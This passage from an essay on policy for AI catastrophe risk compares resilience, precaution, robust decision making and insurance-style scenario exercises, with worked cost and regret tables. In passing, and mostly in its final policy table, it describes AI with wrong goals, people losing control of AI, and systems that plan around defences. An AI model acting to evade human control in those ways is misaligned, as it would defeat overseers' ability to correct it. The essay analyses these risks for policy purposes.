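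People can check forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from them. We will if all losses lie on one curve, as we would expect on the amplification view. But if the worst outcomes have a separate source, as in the last row of the worked example of global shocks, forecasters could be accurate about every smaller loss and still know nothing about the largest.

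For some decisions a rough number is enough. Suppose a safety measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L. It is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is greater than

C/(r × L)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion, it pays for itself at any probability above 0.1 per cent, so people who think the risk is 1 per cent and people who think it is 33 per cent should both support it. If it costs $1 trillion, the probability has to be above 10 per cent, so only the people who think the risk is 33 per cent should support it.

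### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust even this use of probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that a well-founded probability comes either from similar past events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker, and that we have neither for an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish speculative risks, which research might show were zero all along. They put a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals in this group, but not nuclear war. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk can still deserve attention, just as YR4 deserved further measurement while astronomers did not know whether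 it would hit.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from events nobody can predict. They sort the measures into four groups:

- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press
- building up knowledge and skill, including technical expertise in government
- preparing specific defences, such as early warning systems and rules for reporting accidents
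- spreading AI widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

They expect the first three to help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course may be hard, because nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

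In May 2026 they defended this approach against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that limiting who can have powerful AI would gain only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. They point out that security researchers have for years had free tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that these tools came to be used mainly for defence. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. They concede that governments have neglected such work, which requires many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few companies may take only an order from the president.

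The PHP episode partly supports this approach because mass patching largely averted a wave of hacked websites. In the growth model of shocks, the tail exponent also does not fall if responders speed up as much as the damage does. The case for resilience therefore does not require AI to be an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's premise "deeply wrong" but says their policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down the defenders.

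### Precaution against ruin

Resilience helps only if society survives the initial disaster. In a 2014 paper, Taleb and four colleagues argued for a strict precautionary principle, but only for harms that could be both worldwide and irreversible. In such cases, they argued, the people who want to go ahead with an action should have to show that it is safe. They applied this principle to genetically modified crops but generally not to nuclear power, because they thought a reactor accident would do mostly local damage.

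Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up, and that a civilisation cannot recover from ruin. If every new generation of a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the chance that civilisation ends within n generations is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 63 per cent for 100 generations and 95 per cent for 300.

This conclusion depends on the risk staying the same. If people learned enough from each generation to halve the risk from the next, the total could never exceed 2 per cent, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 2. The novelty view gives a reason to expect the risk to rise instead, as systems become more capable than the people testing them.

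Precaution does not always depend on the novelty view. A terrorist who used AI to design a contagious disease could cause worldwide harm without any new kind of mind, so strict rules on dangerous biology make sense on either view. The case for restricting the general capability of AI systems depends much more on the idea that capability itself is the danger. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, object that the precautionary principle gives regulators little help in deciding what to restrict, because it starts from not knowing what the risks are. They also warn that strict rules could push developers into countries with less oversight.

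### Plans for many futures

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a different response to deep uncertainty, called robust decision making. Analysts use computers to test each plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without trying to agree on which is most likely. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, then revise it. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most futures to one that is best in a single future. They often measure a plan by its regret, the difference between its outcome in a given future and the outcome of the best plan for that future.

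A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. The middle columns give the damage each plan allows in three futures:

| Plan | AI resembles earlier technology | Criminals use AI widely | People lose control of AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 0 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Resilience, with powers in reserve | 5 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Strict licensing now | 30 | 15 | 40 | 30 |

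Resilience is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but it never falls more than 20 points behind the best plan. This method doesn't require estimates of how likely each future is, but the result is sensitive to estimates of how bad each future would be under each plan. If the damage from losing control under the resilience plan were 80 instead of 60, the plan's largest regret would rise to 40 and strict licensing would rank first. The method also cannot test a plan against a future missing from the table.

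Winter and Bullock propose a plan of this general kind. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate later, for example by protecting whistleblowers, learning to test new models and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that building this capacity takes so long that governments may be too late if they wait for clear evidence. The argument would hold even if AI only made ordinary shocks come faster. They also say the burden on companies would be negligible, but this may be optimistic because their plan includes mandatory testing before release.

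### Scenarios for insurers and regulators

*Dark Speculation* tries to add to the list of possible futures. Carpenter and colleagues model their approach on an exercise that the American government gives insurers as part of its terrorism insurance programme. The insurers have to imagine that a car bomb has spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday, then work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but the scenario is specific enough for a company to look up which buildings and employees it insures in the area.

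For AI, one group would write equally detailed stories of catastrophe, and a second group, made up of underwriters, would estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next story. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the two groups independent. They think the process would restrain both excessive fear and complacency, and they hope it would also correct what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

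Insurers' estimates of their losses from a catastrophe are more trustworthy than their estimates of its probability. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly had to estimate their losses, which they could calculate from their own policies. They did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was. Underwriters estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe would have no more relevant data than anyone else, so their estimates could be the same kind of number that Harford criticises.

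A detailed scenario with a poorly supported probability estimate may still be more useful than an estimate alone, because it can show where someone could have intervened. Touzet and colleagues write that scenarios are needed for a full picture of the risk, and estimates are needed to weigh costs against benefits. They describe a system in which developers would model their own risks, independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

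### Which policies depend on the novelty view

Most of these measures are reasonable on both views, but some could do harm if governments choose the wrong one:

| Policy | If the amplification view is right | If the novelty view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching, screening and accident reporting | Helps responders keep up with faster shocks | Helps, but may fail against a system that plans around it |
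| Government expertise and powers held in reserve | Helps, because institutions are slow | Helps, if governments act before they lose the chance |
| Scenario exercises | Help, and the list of harms should become more complete | Help less as AI finds methods that nobody listed |
| Strict limits on dangerous biology | Worth considering, since the harm could spread worldwide | Worth considering for the same reason |
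| Open models and wide competition | Probably help defenders and spread power | Could put dangerous systems beyond anyone's control |
| Strict limits on AI capability in general | Costly, and concentrate power in a few hands | Have their strongest justification |

A government cannot fully pursue both of the last two policies, so it could ask which would be easier to correct if it proved to be a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that emergency powers over AI would grow with every new technology and become permanent, but their own history of such powers is more mixed. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. But nobody could recall a dangerous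 model that thousands of people had already downloaded.
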